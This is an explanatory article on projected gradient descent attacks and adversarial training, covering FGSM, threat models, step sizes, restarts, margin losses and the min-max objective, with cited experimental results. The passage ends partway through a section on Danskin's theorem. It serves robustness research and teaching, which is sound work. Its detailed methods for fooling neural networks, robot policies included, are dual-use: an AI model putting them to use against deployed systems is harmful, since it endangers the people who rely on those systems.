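# Projected gradient descent attacks and adversarial training: how they work, how they are tested, and what they show about robot policies

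## Adversarial examples and how an attack is defined

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an algorithm for attacking neural networks. It takes an input that a network handles correctly, such as a photograph, and searches for a small change that makes the output wrong. Adversarial training defends against such attacks by training the network on the altered inputs that the search finds. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) expressed the attack and the defence as a single optimisation problem. PGD and adversarial training became the usual starting point for measuring and improving robustness, first in image classifiers and recently in vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

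Projected gradient descent attacks and adversarial training both involve adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong output.

### A classifier and its two gradients

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class labels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is represented as a list x of 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel), usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes one score per class, a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. The scores depend on the network's weights θ, often many millions of numbers, which are set during training. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on image x when the correct label is y. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the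 probability that the network gives to y. It is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

Training the network requires knowing how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The gradient with respect to the weights, ∇θL, is the list of these slopes, one per weight. Each training step moves the weights in the direction opposite the gradient to reduce the loss.

An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss would change if each pixel value changed slightly. This is the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which has 3,072 entries for the small colour image. Backpropagation can compute it as well as the gradient with respect to the weights. The attacker then raises the loss by moving the image in the direction of ∇ₓL.

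Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used gradients in this way to search for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a wrong label of their choosing. They used a general-purpose optimiser called box-constrained L-BFGS (the "box" keeps every pixel value within its legal range), which found such changes reliably. On some datasets, including the large photograph collection ImageNet, the altered images looked the same as the originals to the human eye. Networks with other architectures, or trained on other images, often misclassified the altered images too, so a quirk in one network's training is unlikely to explain the errors.

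### The linear explanation

Early guesses at the cause ran to extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite, that the networks are too linear. Their argument starts from the simplest possible model, a linear score:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker adds a change η to the input, where no entry of η exceeds ε in absolute value. The score then changes by w·η. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so each input raises the score by ε|wᵢ|. The total increase is ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or εmn if m is the average absolute value of the weights.

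If n = 3,072, the average weight is 0.01 and ε = 8/255, each colour value can move by up to 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of its range. Together these changes move the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. In a two-class model that answers "cat" whenever the score is positive, a score of 0.9 corresponds to 71% confidence in "cat" under the usual logistic formula. The attack lowers that score to −0.06, which changes the model's answer to the other class.

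With the same ε and the same average weight, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values) would give a shift of about 47. If the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖₂ = √(w₁² + … + wₙ²), stayed fixed instead as the image grew, the shift could grow at most in proportion to the square root of n. In both cases, the shift grows while the largest change to any one value stays the same.

### Worst-case changes and random noise

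The attack depends on how the signs are chosen. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to add or subtract 8/255 at each of the 3,072 positions. Every value changes by as much as before, but the terms wᵢηᵢ now have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and a typical size of ε‖w‖₂. If every weight has size 0.01, that typical size is 0.017, compared with 0.96 for the attacker's signs, which is larger by a factor of √3,072, or about 55.

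Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version. Let r be the straight-line distance from an image to the nearest point at which the label changes, and let d be the number of input values. With high probability, noise in a random direction changes the label only when its length reaches the order of √d · r. The result holds for linear classifiers, and for nonlinear ones whose decision boundary (the surface where the label changes) curves gently enough. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended it to other measures of the noise's size. For uniform noise with a cap on each value, the factor is again of order √d for a typical weight vector. The factor disappears for a classifier that depends on a single input value, because an attack can then only work by changing that value,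 which the noise also changes.

A network can therefore pass a demanding noise test even when there is an adversarial example very close to the test image. An attacker can also find an adversarial example without searching in every direction. Fawzi and colleagues also found that restricting the search to a random subspace of m of the d input dimensions increases the minimum length of the change by a factor of √(d/m), so with 1% of the dimensions, a change ten times as long is enough.

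### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that its common building blocks are close to linear by design, since that makes them easy to train. So they treated the loss as linear around the image and applied the same recipe, with the input gradient in place of w:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the sign of each slope, so it moves every value with a nonzero slope by exactly ε. It requires one gradient computation.

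FGSM's single step assumes that the slopes measured at the original image still hold at distance ε. In logistic regression the signs of the slopes don't change, so FGSM finds the most damaging change within ε. It raised the error rate of a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. In a deep network, a slope can reverse partway along the step, so the step may land somewhere less harmful than a point it skipped. A successful FGSM attack therefore proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one is only weak evidence that none exists, which is why later attacks take many small steps and measure the gradient again at each.

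Still, one step was often enough to fool a network in 2014. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a maxout network (built from piecewise linear units) misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on random noise made little difference. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel and another with uniform noise in the same range, and FGSM still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, respectively.

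Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image along the FGSM direction and tracked the class scores. The scores were nearly piecewise linear, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range, so adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than small pockets. This also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in another. When a maxout network and a much simpler softmax model both misclassified the same adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that linearity explained every such error.

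Researchers still disagree about whether adversarial examples arise from geometry or from network architecture. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to four resolutions, trained separate classifiers at each, and measured the smallest distortion that fooled them on 90% of images. For an undefended classifier built on the image encoder CLIP, the typical change per colour value fell from about a third of a step on the 255-step scale at 64 by 64 pixels to about a tenth of a step at 400 by 400. The total length of the change roughly doubled, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. These results fit the idea that many small changes accumulate. But several proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable assume that each class of images spreads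 smoothly over the input space, and the same experiments showed that real classes are packed into tiny volumes.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, favour a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. They sampled images that a standard network assigned to one class with over 90% confidence, most of them unrecognisable to people, and found that the set extends over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions. By the same measure, natural photographs of a class occupy about 10. If the "cat" region extends over nearly every dimension, nearly every picture of a dog is close to some part of it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, though this correlation may have other causes. The explanation is disputed, but an attacker can use the gradient without knowing why the attack works.

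### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the target model. Without a limit on the change, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and claim to have fooled the classifier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a defence needs a threat model to make its claims falsifiable. Without one, the claim that a defence works is often either impossible to test or trivially false. The paper divides a threat model's assumptions into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

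For capabilities, Mądry and colleagues write down a set S of allowed changes δ. The two usual choices limit the size of δ by a number ε, the perturbation budget:

- The **ℓ∞ ball** requires max|δᵢ| ≤ ε. It contains all images in which no single pixel value differs from the original by more than ε.
- The **ℓ2 ball** requires √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ε. It limits the straight-line length of the whole change and lets the attacker decide how to spend it.

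The same ε means different things under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on a 32 by 32 colour image lets the attacker move one colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 of them by about 2.3 steps out of 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 would let the attacker move every value by half its range, enough to turn any picture into uniform grey. Units also matter. The MNIST budget of 0.25 above is about 64/255, eight times the common 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it because people can still read the digits, which are almost pure black and white. Some studies also rescale the data before applying ε, so their ε no longer refers to the 0-to-1 pixel range.

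Both balls only roughly approximate the set of images that look the same to a person. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can move it far outside either ball, although nobody would notice the change. A printed patch stuck on an object breaks the per-pixel limit while covering only part of the view. Mądry and colleagues left better measures of perceptual similarity to future work.

The attacker's goal can be untargeted or targeted. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), C(x′) is the label that the classifier gives to the altered image, and y is the correct label. An untargeted attack succeeds when C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only when C(x′) = y\*, a label that the attacker picked beforehand. For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for y\* instead of raising the loss for y, so FGSM becomes x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y\*)). Malekzadeh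 Goradel and colleagues found that targeted attacks required only modestly more distortion than untargeted ones, and that the difference shrank as resolution rose.

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can't, and must either work from the model's outputs on chosen inputs or build adversarial examples on a substitute network, which may not transfer to the target. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists grey-box and no-box access. Most evaluations assume white-box access, even where a real attacker would be unlikely to have it, because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. Another reason is that a defence that depends on secrecy fails once its details leak.

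Results under different threat models aren't comparable. For example, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, includes both the success rate of a backdoor planted during training and the drop in task performance caused by an adversarial patch. Both are percentages, but they measure different risks.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under a named attack at a named ε. Many papers report the attack success rate instead, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count it only over inputs that the model got right to begin with. The three quantities then obey a simple rule:

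robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

If a model has 90% clean accuracy and an attack causes it to lose half of its correct answers, the attack's success rate is 50% and the model's robust accuracy is 45%. Reading that success rate as 50% robust accuracy overstates the true figure by five percentage points. For a given success rate, the error is larger when clean accuracy is lower.

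A model with high clean accuracy can have no robust accuracy at all. Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, and found 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. An input counts as robust only if *no* allowed change makes the model misclassify it, and nobody can check every point in a ball of 3,072 dimensions. Researchers therefore run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. A better attack may fool the model on some of these, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and testing with only a single FGSM step can leave that bound far too high.

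## How the PGD attack works

FGSM measures the slopes once, at the original image, and uses the whole budget ε in a single step. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) replaced that step with a series of smaller ones. Its basic iterative method, or iterative FGSM, moves every pixel value by 1 out of 255 in the direction that raises the loss, clips any value more than ε from the original, then measures the slopes at the new image and repeats. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, so the attack takes 10 steps at ε = 8, enough to reach the edge of the ball.

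Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM and the iterative method against the Inception v3 classifier on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM roughly halved the accuracy even at the smallest budget, ε = 2, but raising the budget to 32 reduced accuracy little further. Below ε = 48, the iterative method was the stronger attack, and its changes were fine enough to leave the images recognisable.

Mądry and colleagues kept this loop but started it at random points in the ball. They described it as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for constrained optimisation. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software collection of attacks, lists the two methods separately. Both take a budget, a step size and a number of steps, but PGD also restarts from many points.

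### The algorithm

The attacker keeps the network's weights θ fixed and chooses a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps K and a number of starts R. For an image x with correct label y, pixel values between 0 and 1, and an ℓ∞ ball, PGD runs as follows:

1. Draw a random starting point x′ by adding a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value of x. Clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
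2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x′, y) at the current point x′.
3. Move each value of x′ by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project x′ back into the allowed set. Any value more than ε away from its original goes back to the limit, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 goes back to 0 or 1.
5. Check the network's prediction at x′. If it is wrong, save x′ and stop.
6. Return to line 2 until the run has taken K steps.
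7. Return to line 1 until the attack has made R starts. If none of them fooled the network, keep the point with the highest loss.

Lines 2 to 4 fit into one formula, in which Π stands for the projection:

x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y)))

Projection moves a point that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Finding that point can be hard for a complicated set, but the ℓ∞ ball is a box, so clipping each value separately gives the exact answer (Cevher, 2023, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*). On the 255-step scale with ε = 8, a value that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that began at 250 must stay between 242 and 255, the top of the scale. A value that reaches its limit can stay there while the others keep moving.

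An image counts as robust only if the attack fails from every starting point, so the results must be combined image by image. Suppose the attack fools the network on 30% of the images from one starting point and on a completely different 30% from another. Its success rate is then 60%, although the average over the two starting points is 30%.

The full attack needs up to K × R gradient computations per image, or 200 for 20 steps and 10 starts, compared with one for FGSM. The check in line 5 avoids many of these computations on images that are easy to attack. But *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard PGD code in three popular attack libraries omits this check and always runs all K steps.

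A targeted version uses the attacker's chosen label y\* in the loss and subtracts the step in line 3 instead of adding it. Kurakin and colleagues chose the class the network rated least likely for each image, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane instead of another breed of dog. This attack made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small ε.

### Why the step uses the sign

Let g be the gradient at the current point. A short step η changes the loss by approximately g·η, and this approximation is more accurate than in FGSM because the step is shorter. By the same argument as in FGSM, if no value may move by more than α, the best step is α · sign(g), which raises the loss by about α(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

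Under an ℓ2 limit, the step's length may not exceed α, so a larger change to one pixel value leaves less room to change the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·η ≤ ‖g‖₂‖η‖₂, with equality when η points in the same direction as g. The best step is therefore η = αg/‖g‖₂, which changes each pixel value in proportion to its slope. With g = (4, −3) and α = 0.1, the ℓ∞ step is (0.1, −0.1) and raises the loss by about 0.7, while the ℓ2 step is (0.08, −0.06) and raises it by about 0.5.

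For the ℓ2 projection, if the total change δ = x′ − x is longer than ε, the attacker multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens it to length ε without changing its direction. Clipping x′ to the pixel range afterwards can only shorten the change further.

Both rules discard the gradient's overall size, which can vary greatly between images and networks. An attacker could instead add a multiple of the raw gradient, which Cevher presents as the textbook method, but a step size that suits one network may then be far too small for another. Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps because they make the step size easier to set.

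The name "descent" is misleading because every step increases the loss. Minimising −L is the same as maximising L, so Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent on the negative loss. Cevher calls the name incorrect and prefers "ascent". Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) make the same point in a footnote to *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* but keep the acronym PGD.

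### A loss with two maxima

A loss with only two inputs shows how a single jump can fail. Let a and b be the changes to two pixel values, measured in units of ε so that each must lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

L = 1.2a + 0.8b − 2ab

The slope in a is 1.2 − 2b, and the slope in b is 0.8 − 2a. Both are positive at the original image, (0, 0), so FGSM jumps to (1, 1), where the loss is 1.2 + 0.8 − 2 = 0, the same as at the start. Either change alone would have raised the loss, but the term −2ab cancels the gain when the attacker makes both.

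PGD with a step of 0.5 also sets out towards (1, 1), but it measures the slopes again halfway:

| Point (a, b) | Slope in a | Slope in b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| (1, −0.5) | 2.2 | −1.2 | 1.8 |
| (1, −1) | 3.2 | −1.2 | 2.4 |

At (0.5, 0.5) the slope in b has become negative, so b starts to decrease while a keeps increasing. From (1, 0) onwards, each gradient step moves a above 1 and the projection returns it to 1. At (1, −1) every uphill direction leads out of the box, so the attack stays there with a loss of 2.4, the highest value in the box.

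PGD can end at a different point if it starts from a different one. From (−0.5, 0.5), it moves to (0, 1), then (−0.5, 1), then (−1, 1), where the loss is 1.6. This corner is a local maximum because any small move within the box lowers the loss, although the loss is higher elsewhere in the box. If the network made a mistake only when the loss exceeded 2, the attack would succeed from (0, 0) but fail from (−0.5, 0.5).

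With very small steps, every start below the line b = a + 0.2 ends at the higher maximum, (1, −1), and every start above it ends at the lower one, (−1, 1). The attack therefore misses the higher maximum 40.5% of the time with one random start and about 1% of the time with five.

### Step size and number of steps

The step size and the number of steps together determine how far the attack can travel. In the two-variable example, an attack with a step size of 0.25 takes eight steps to reach (1, −1). After four steps, it has only reached (1, 0), where the loss is 1.2. If the step size is too large, the attack may never reach (1, −1). With a step size of 1, it jumps to (1, 1), where both slopes are negative, then back to (0, 0), and repeats these two moves indefinitely.

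Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST, with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, they used 7 steps of size 2 in training and 20 in their hardest test. A pixel value that starts at one edge of the ball must change by 2ε to reach the other edge, which is 0.6 on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10. The 40 MNIST steps can change it by at most 0.4, and the 7 CIFAR-10 training steps by at most 14, so neither can cross the full width of the ball.

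Taking more steps made the attack much stronger against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, which classified 95.2% of the clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 32.7% under single-step FGSM, 4.1% under 7-step PGD and 3.5% under 20-step PGD. After adversarial training, the same architecture scored 56.1%, 50.0% and 45.8% under these attacks. Going from 7 to 20 steps lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 4.2 points, but the undefended network's by only 0.6, because it was already classifying few images correctly.

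Doldo and colleagues measured how many steps PGD took to succeed on each image. They attacked 12 defended networks with a step size of ε/4 and a limit of 1,000 steps. Among the images that PGD attacked successfully, the median was two or three steps, depending on the network. But a few images can take thousands of steps, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

Doldo and colleagues also found that on many of the images PGD fails to attack, the run reaches the boundary of the ball, where a fixed step can carry it past the best point and the next step can carry it back. If the attack returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same moves forever, because each move depends only on the gradient at the current point and a fixed step size. They stopped each run at its first repeated point. This cut the number of steps by up to 96% without changing the measured robust accuracy,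 though it saved less than 2% for two of the 12 networks.

Later work has settled on larger steps than Mądry's 0.01 (ε/30) on MNIST. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses 20 steps of ε/4, with three random starts per image. In tests on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, the loss levelled off before step 20. This is weak evidence that the attack has found the worst point, because the loss also levels off when a run gets stuck at a poor local maximum. Durgule found similar average loss curves for adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially.

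The best step size varies from network to network. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that a step of 0.007 gave a stronger attack than 0.01 on its model. On each of four datasets, Gowal and colleagues found a setting that worked better than sign steps of about ε/10, a common default. They usually begin with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel using past gradients, and cut the step size tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters. Large early steps search more of the ball, and small late steps can reach a maximum that a fixed step would keep overshooting. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists a smoother schedule that falls from 2ε to 0. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) drew the step sizes at random and outperformed standard PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without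 extra computation.

### Restarts

Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained MNIST network with different numbers of steps and starts at ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Gradient computations per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

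Running the attack from twenty starting points instead of one lowered the accuracy by 2.8 percentage points at 40 steps and by 2.5 at 100 steps. Restarts have much less effect on many networks for colour images. Doldo and colleagues tested seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks with a version of PGD that jumped to a new random point whenever it began to repeat itself. The jumps lowered the measured robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points.

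To explain this difference, Gowal and colleagues point to their finding that the scores of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks change almost linearly near a test image, while those of Mądry's MNIST network do not. An irregular loss has more local maxima where a run can get stuck, so the starting point matters more. However, many random starts may repeat the same search, since earlier work cited in *Alternating Objectives* suggests that different random points in the ball can produce nearly identical network outputs.

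If computing time is unlimited, more steps and more starts can only help the attack. When it is limited, Gowal and colleagues advise tuning the optimiser, the loss and the step size with a single start, then using the remaining time for restarts.

### Cross-entropy and margin losses

The attacker wants the network to output a wrong label, but the label has no useful gradient to follow because it changes only at the decision boundary, and abruptly. PGD therefore changes the input to increase a substitute loss. This is usually cross-entropy, because the network was already trained with it, but increasing cross-entropy can lead the attack to an input that the network still labels correctly.

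Cevher illustrates this with four classes and a picture of a dog. At one point in the ball, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. At another, it gives the correct class 0.26 and the other three 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. The network therefore misclassifies the picture at the first point but still classifies it as a dog at the second. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it is −ln 0.49 = 0.71 at the first point and −ln 0.26 = 1.35 at the second. Because PGD maximizes cross-entropy, it ranks the second point higher, even though the attack fails there.

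If the cross-entropy loss on an input is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the classifier's answer is correct, because the correct class has more than half of the probability. If the loss is above ln C, where C is the number of classes, the answer is wrong, because the correct class has less than 1/C of the probability and some other class must have more. With ten classes, ln C ≈ 2.30, so the answer can be right or wrong when the loss is between 0.69 and 2.30.

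A margin loss compares the correct class with its strongest rival. If zᵢ is the network's score for class i before the softmax function, the margin loss is

M = (largest zᵢ among the wrong classes) − z_y

M is negative when the network is right and positive when it is wrong. In Cevher's example, M is ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04 at the point that fools the network and ln(0.25/0.26) = −0.04 at the other, so maximizing M now selects the first point. M is closely related to a loss that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed, so many papers call it the CW loss. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) counts an attack as successful once this loss reaches zero.

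Another reason Carlini and Wagner replaced cross-entropy is that its gradient can vanish, according to *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022). The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score is that class's probability minus 1, so at 99.99% confidence it is only −0.0001. The sign step makes up for a small slope, but if the computer rounds the slope to zero, its sign is also zero and the pixel doesn't move. The margin loss has a slope of −1 with respect to the correct class's score and +1 with respect to the strongest rival's, however confident the network is.

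The two losses often perform about equally. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46.8% accuracy under 30 steps of PGD on the CW loss and 45.8% under 20 steps on cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues found the two losses similar on most networks, with the CW loss slightly more effective on some.

The margin loss can also make an attack fail, because the wrong class with the highest score at the starting point may be one that can't overtake the correct class anywhere in the ball. Gowal and colleagues describe an example with a single input value and three classes. Moving the input to the right brings class 1's score close to the correct class's score but never above it, while moving the input far enough to the left gives class 2 the highest score. A random start in the right half moves towards class 1 and fails, so two random starts succeed only 75% of the time. Their MultiTargeted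 attack runs PGD once for each wrong class, maximising that class's score minus the correct class's score. In this example, two runs are enough to succeed every time.

On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the MultiTargeted attack with a single start per class beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of starts. On Mądry's more irregular MNIST network, ordinary PGD with more starts did slightly better than MultiTargeted for the same amount of computation.

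### The loss landscape inside the ball

Gradient methods are not guaranteed in general to find the highest point of a deep network's loss, which is a complicated function of thousands of pixel values. To test how much the starting point matters in practice, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. They started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each image and ran it until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, with cross-entropy as the loss.

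The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. In separate plots of 20 runs per image, the loss rose in a fairly consistent way and levelled off after a few steps. It levelled off at a much lower value in the adversarially trained networks.

The runs ended at different points. Pairs of end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be on average, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees, as expected for unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss fell by a constant factor towards the middle and rose again, so the end points were separate maxima. The loss along the whole line was still considerably higher than at a random point in the ball.

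The loss in the two-variable example has a similar dip on the line from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), falling from 2.4 to about 0 and rising again to 1.6. But the lower maximum is a third below the higher one, a much wider spread than Mądry and colleagues found in real networks.

They also found successful changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. The corner (−1, 1) in the example is one such change. The slopes at (0, 0) are 1.2 and 0.8, so a linear forecast of the change in loss at that corner is −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4, and FGSM could never choose it from (0, 0). The actual loss there is 1.6.

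### The first-order-adversary conjecture

Based on these experiments, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, would find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. PGD would then be a "universal" first-order adversary, and a network that withstood it would withstand every other first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can break it, even if an unlimited attacker could. They considered first-order attackers a reasonable equivalent of these limited attackers because gradient methods solve most optimisation problems in machine learning.

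The experiments show only that PGD's own end points had similar losses, on ten images from two datasets. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher values might exist. If 3 in every 100,000 random starts led to a better maximum, their experiment would have had about a 95% chance of finding it, but it could easily have missed one that PGD reached less often. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so its ℓ∞ ball has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶. An attack that searches the ball differently might reach maxima that PGD almost never reaches.

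Runs from different starts can also reach similar losses but produce different labels. When those losses are close to the point where the network changes its answer, a small difference decides whether the attack succeeds. This is consistent with the MNIST results, where using 20 starts fooled the network on images where a single start had failed.

As further evidence, Mądry and colleagues reported that their networks, trained against PGD alone, resisted a wide range of other attacks. They also published the networks and invited others to break them. By 2019, the public leaderboards listed 89.62% robust accuracy on MNIST under PGD with 100 steps and 50 starts, and 45.21% on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps and 10 starts. Gowal and colleagues lowered these figures to 88.21% with a tuned PGD attack of 1,000 steps and 1,800 starts, and to 44.03% by alternating MultiTargeted with the margin loss. These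 far larger, better-tuned searches lowered accuracy by only 1.4 and 1.2 points, which fits the conjecture well for these two networks.

The gain was larger on a third network, a CIFAR-10 model trained with a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. Its published robust accuracy was 56.53%, measured with 1,000 steps of iterative FGSM, and MultiTargeted reduced it to 53.07%. Whether this counts against the conjecture depends on what "PGD" includes. MultiTargeted is projected gradient ascent with a different loss, so a supporter can count its result as a success for PGD. If the term covers every loss, optimiser and schedule, the conjecture is more plausible, but we can conclude little from it about a test that uses one particular setting.

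The conjecture also leaves out attacks that do not use gradients. A network's gradients can give PGD no useful direction even when adversarial examples are nearby, and a gradient-free attack may then find examples that PGD misses.

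## How adversarial training with PGD works

Adversarial training alternates the PGD attack with ordinary weight updates. PGD alters a batch of training images, and the training algorithm updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. PGD then uses the new weights to alter the next batch.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss over the data:

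min over θ of E[L(θ, x, y)]

E stands for the average over images x and their labels y. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause there:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner maximization is the attack. For fixed weights θ and one image, it searches the allowed set S, such as the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, for the change δ that makes the loss largest. The adversarial loss ρ(θ) is the average of these largest losses over the data. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to make ρ(θ) as small as possible.

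The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses δ after seeing the weights, as a white-box attacker would. If the attacker had to choose one altered copy of each image before training began, the network could learn those copies and still fail on other changes in S.

Objectives of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. Mądry and colleagues used theirs to describe earlier defences as different ways of solving the same problem. Training on FGSM images, for example, uses a linear approximation of the loss inside the ball, and training on PGD images uses a closer approximation.

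### The training loop

The loop takes a budget ε, an attack step size α and a number of attack steps K:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Run K steps of PGD on each image against the current weights θ, from one random starting point in the ball. Keep the final point x′.
3. Compute the average loss on the altered images and its gradient with respect to θ, treating each x′ as a fixed input.
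4. Move θ a small step in the direction opposite the gradient.
5. Return to line 1 with the next batch, until training ends.

The attack runs all K steps even if the network is already wrong after two, because the goal is to maximize the loss, not just to cause a mistake. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per image, since each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up in training.

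Each attack step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the image. The weight update needs one more of each. With K attack steps, adversarial training therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training for the same number of batches. That is 8 times with the 7 steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and 41 times with their 40 steps on MNIST. Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, identify this extra computation as the main obstacle to using such methods on larger datasets.

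Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered images. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had trained an Inception v3 classifier on a mix of clean and altered ImageNet images. They altered 16 of the 32 images in each batch and gave each altered image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one. This worked better for them than altering the whole batch.

### Danskin's theorem

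Line 3 of the loop treats x′ as fixed, although PGD computed it from the weights and the most damaging change to the image depends on them. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s shows when the correct gradient can be computed without differentiating through the whole attack.

Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image and φ(θ) for its maximum over all δ in S. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, as the usual balls are, and that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists everywhere and varies continuously with θ and δ. If exactly one change δ\* attains the maximum, then

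∇φ(θ) = ∇θ g(θ, δ\*)

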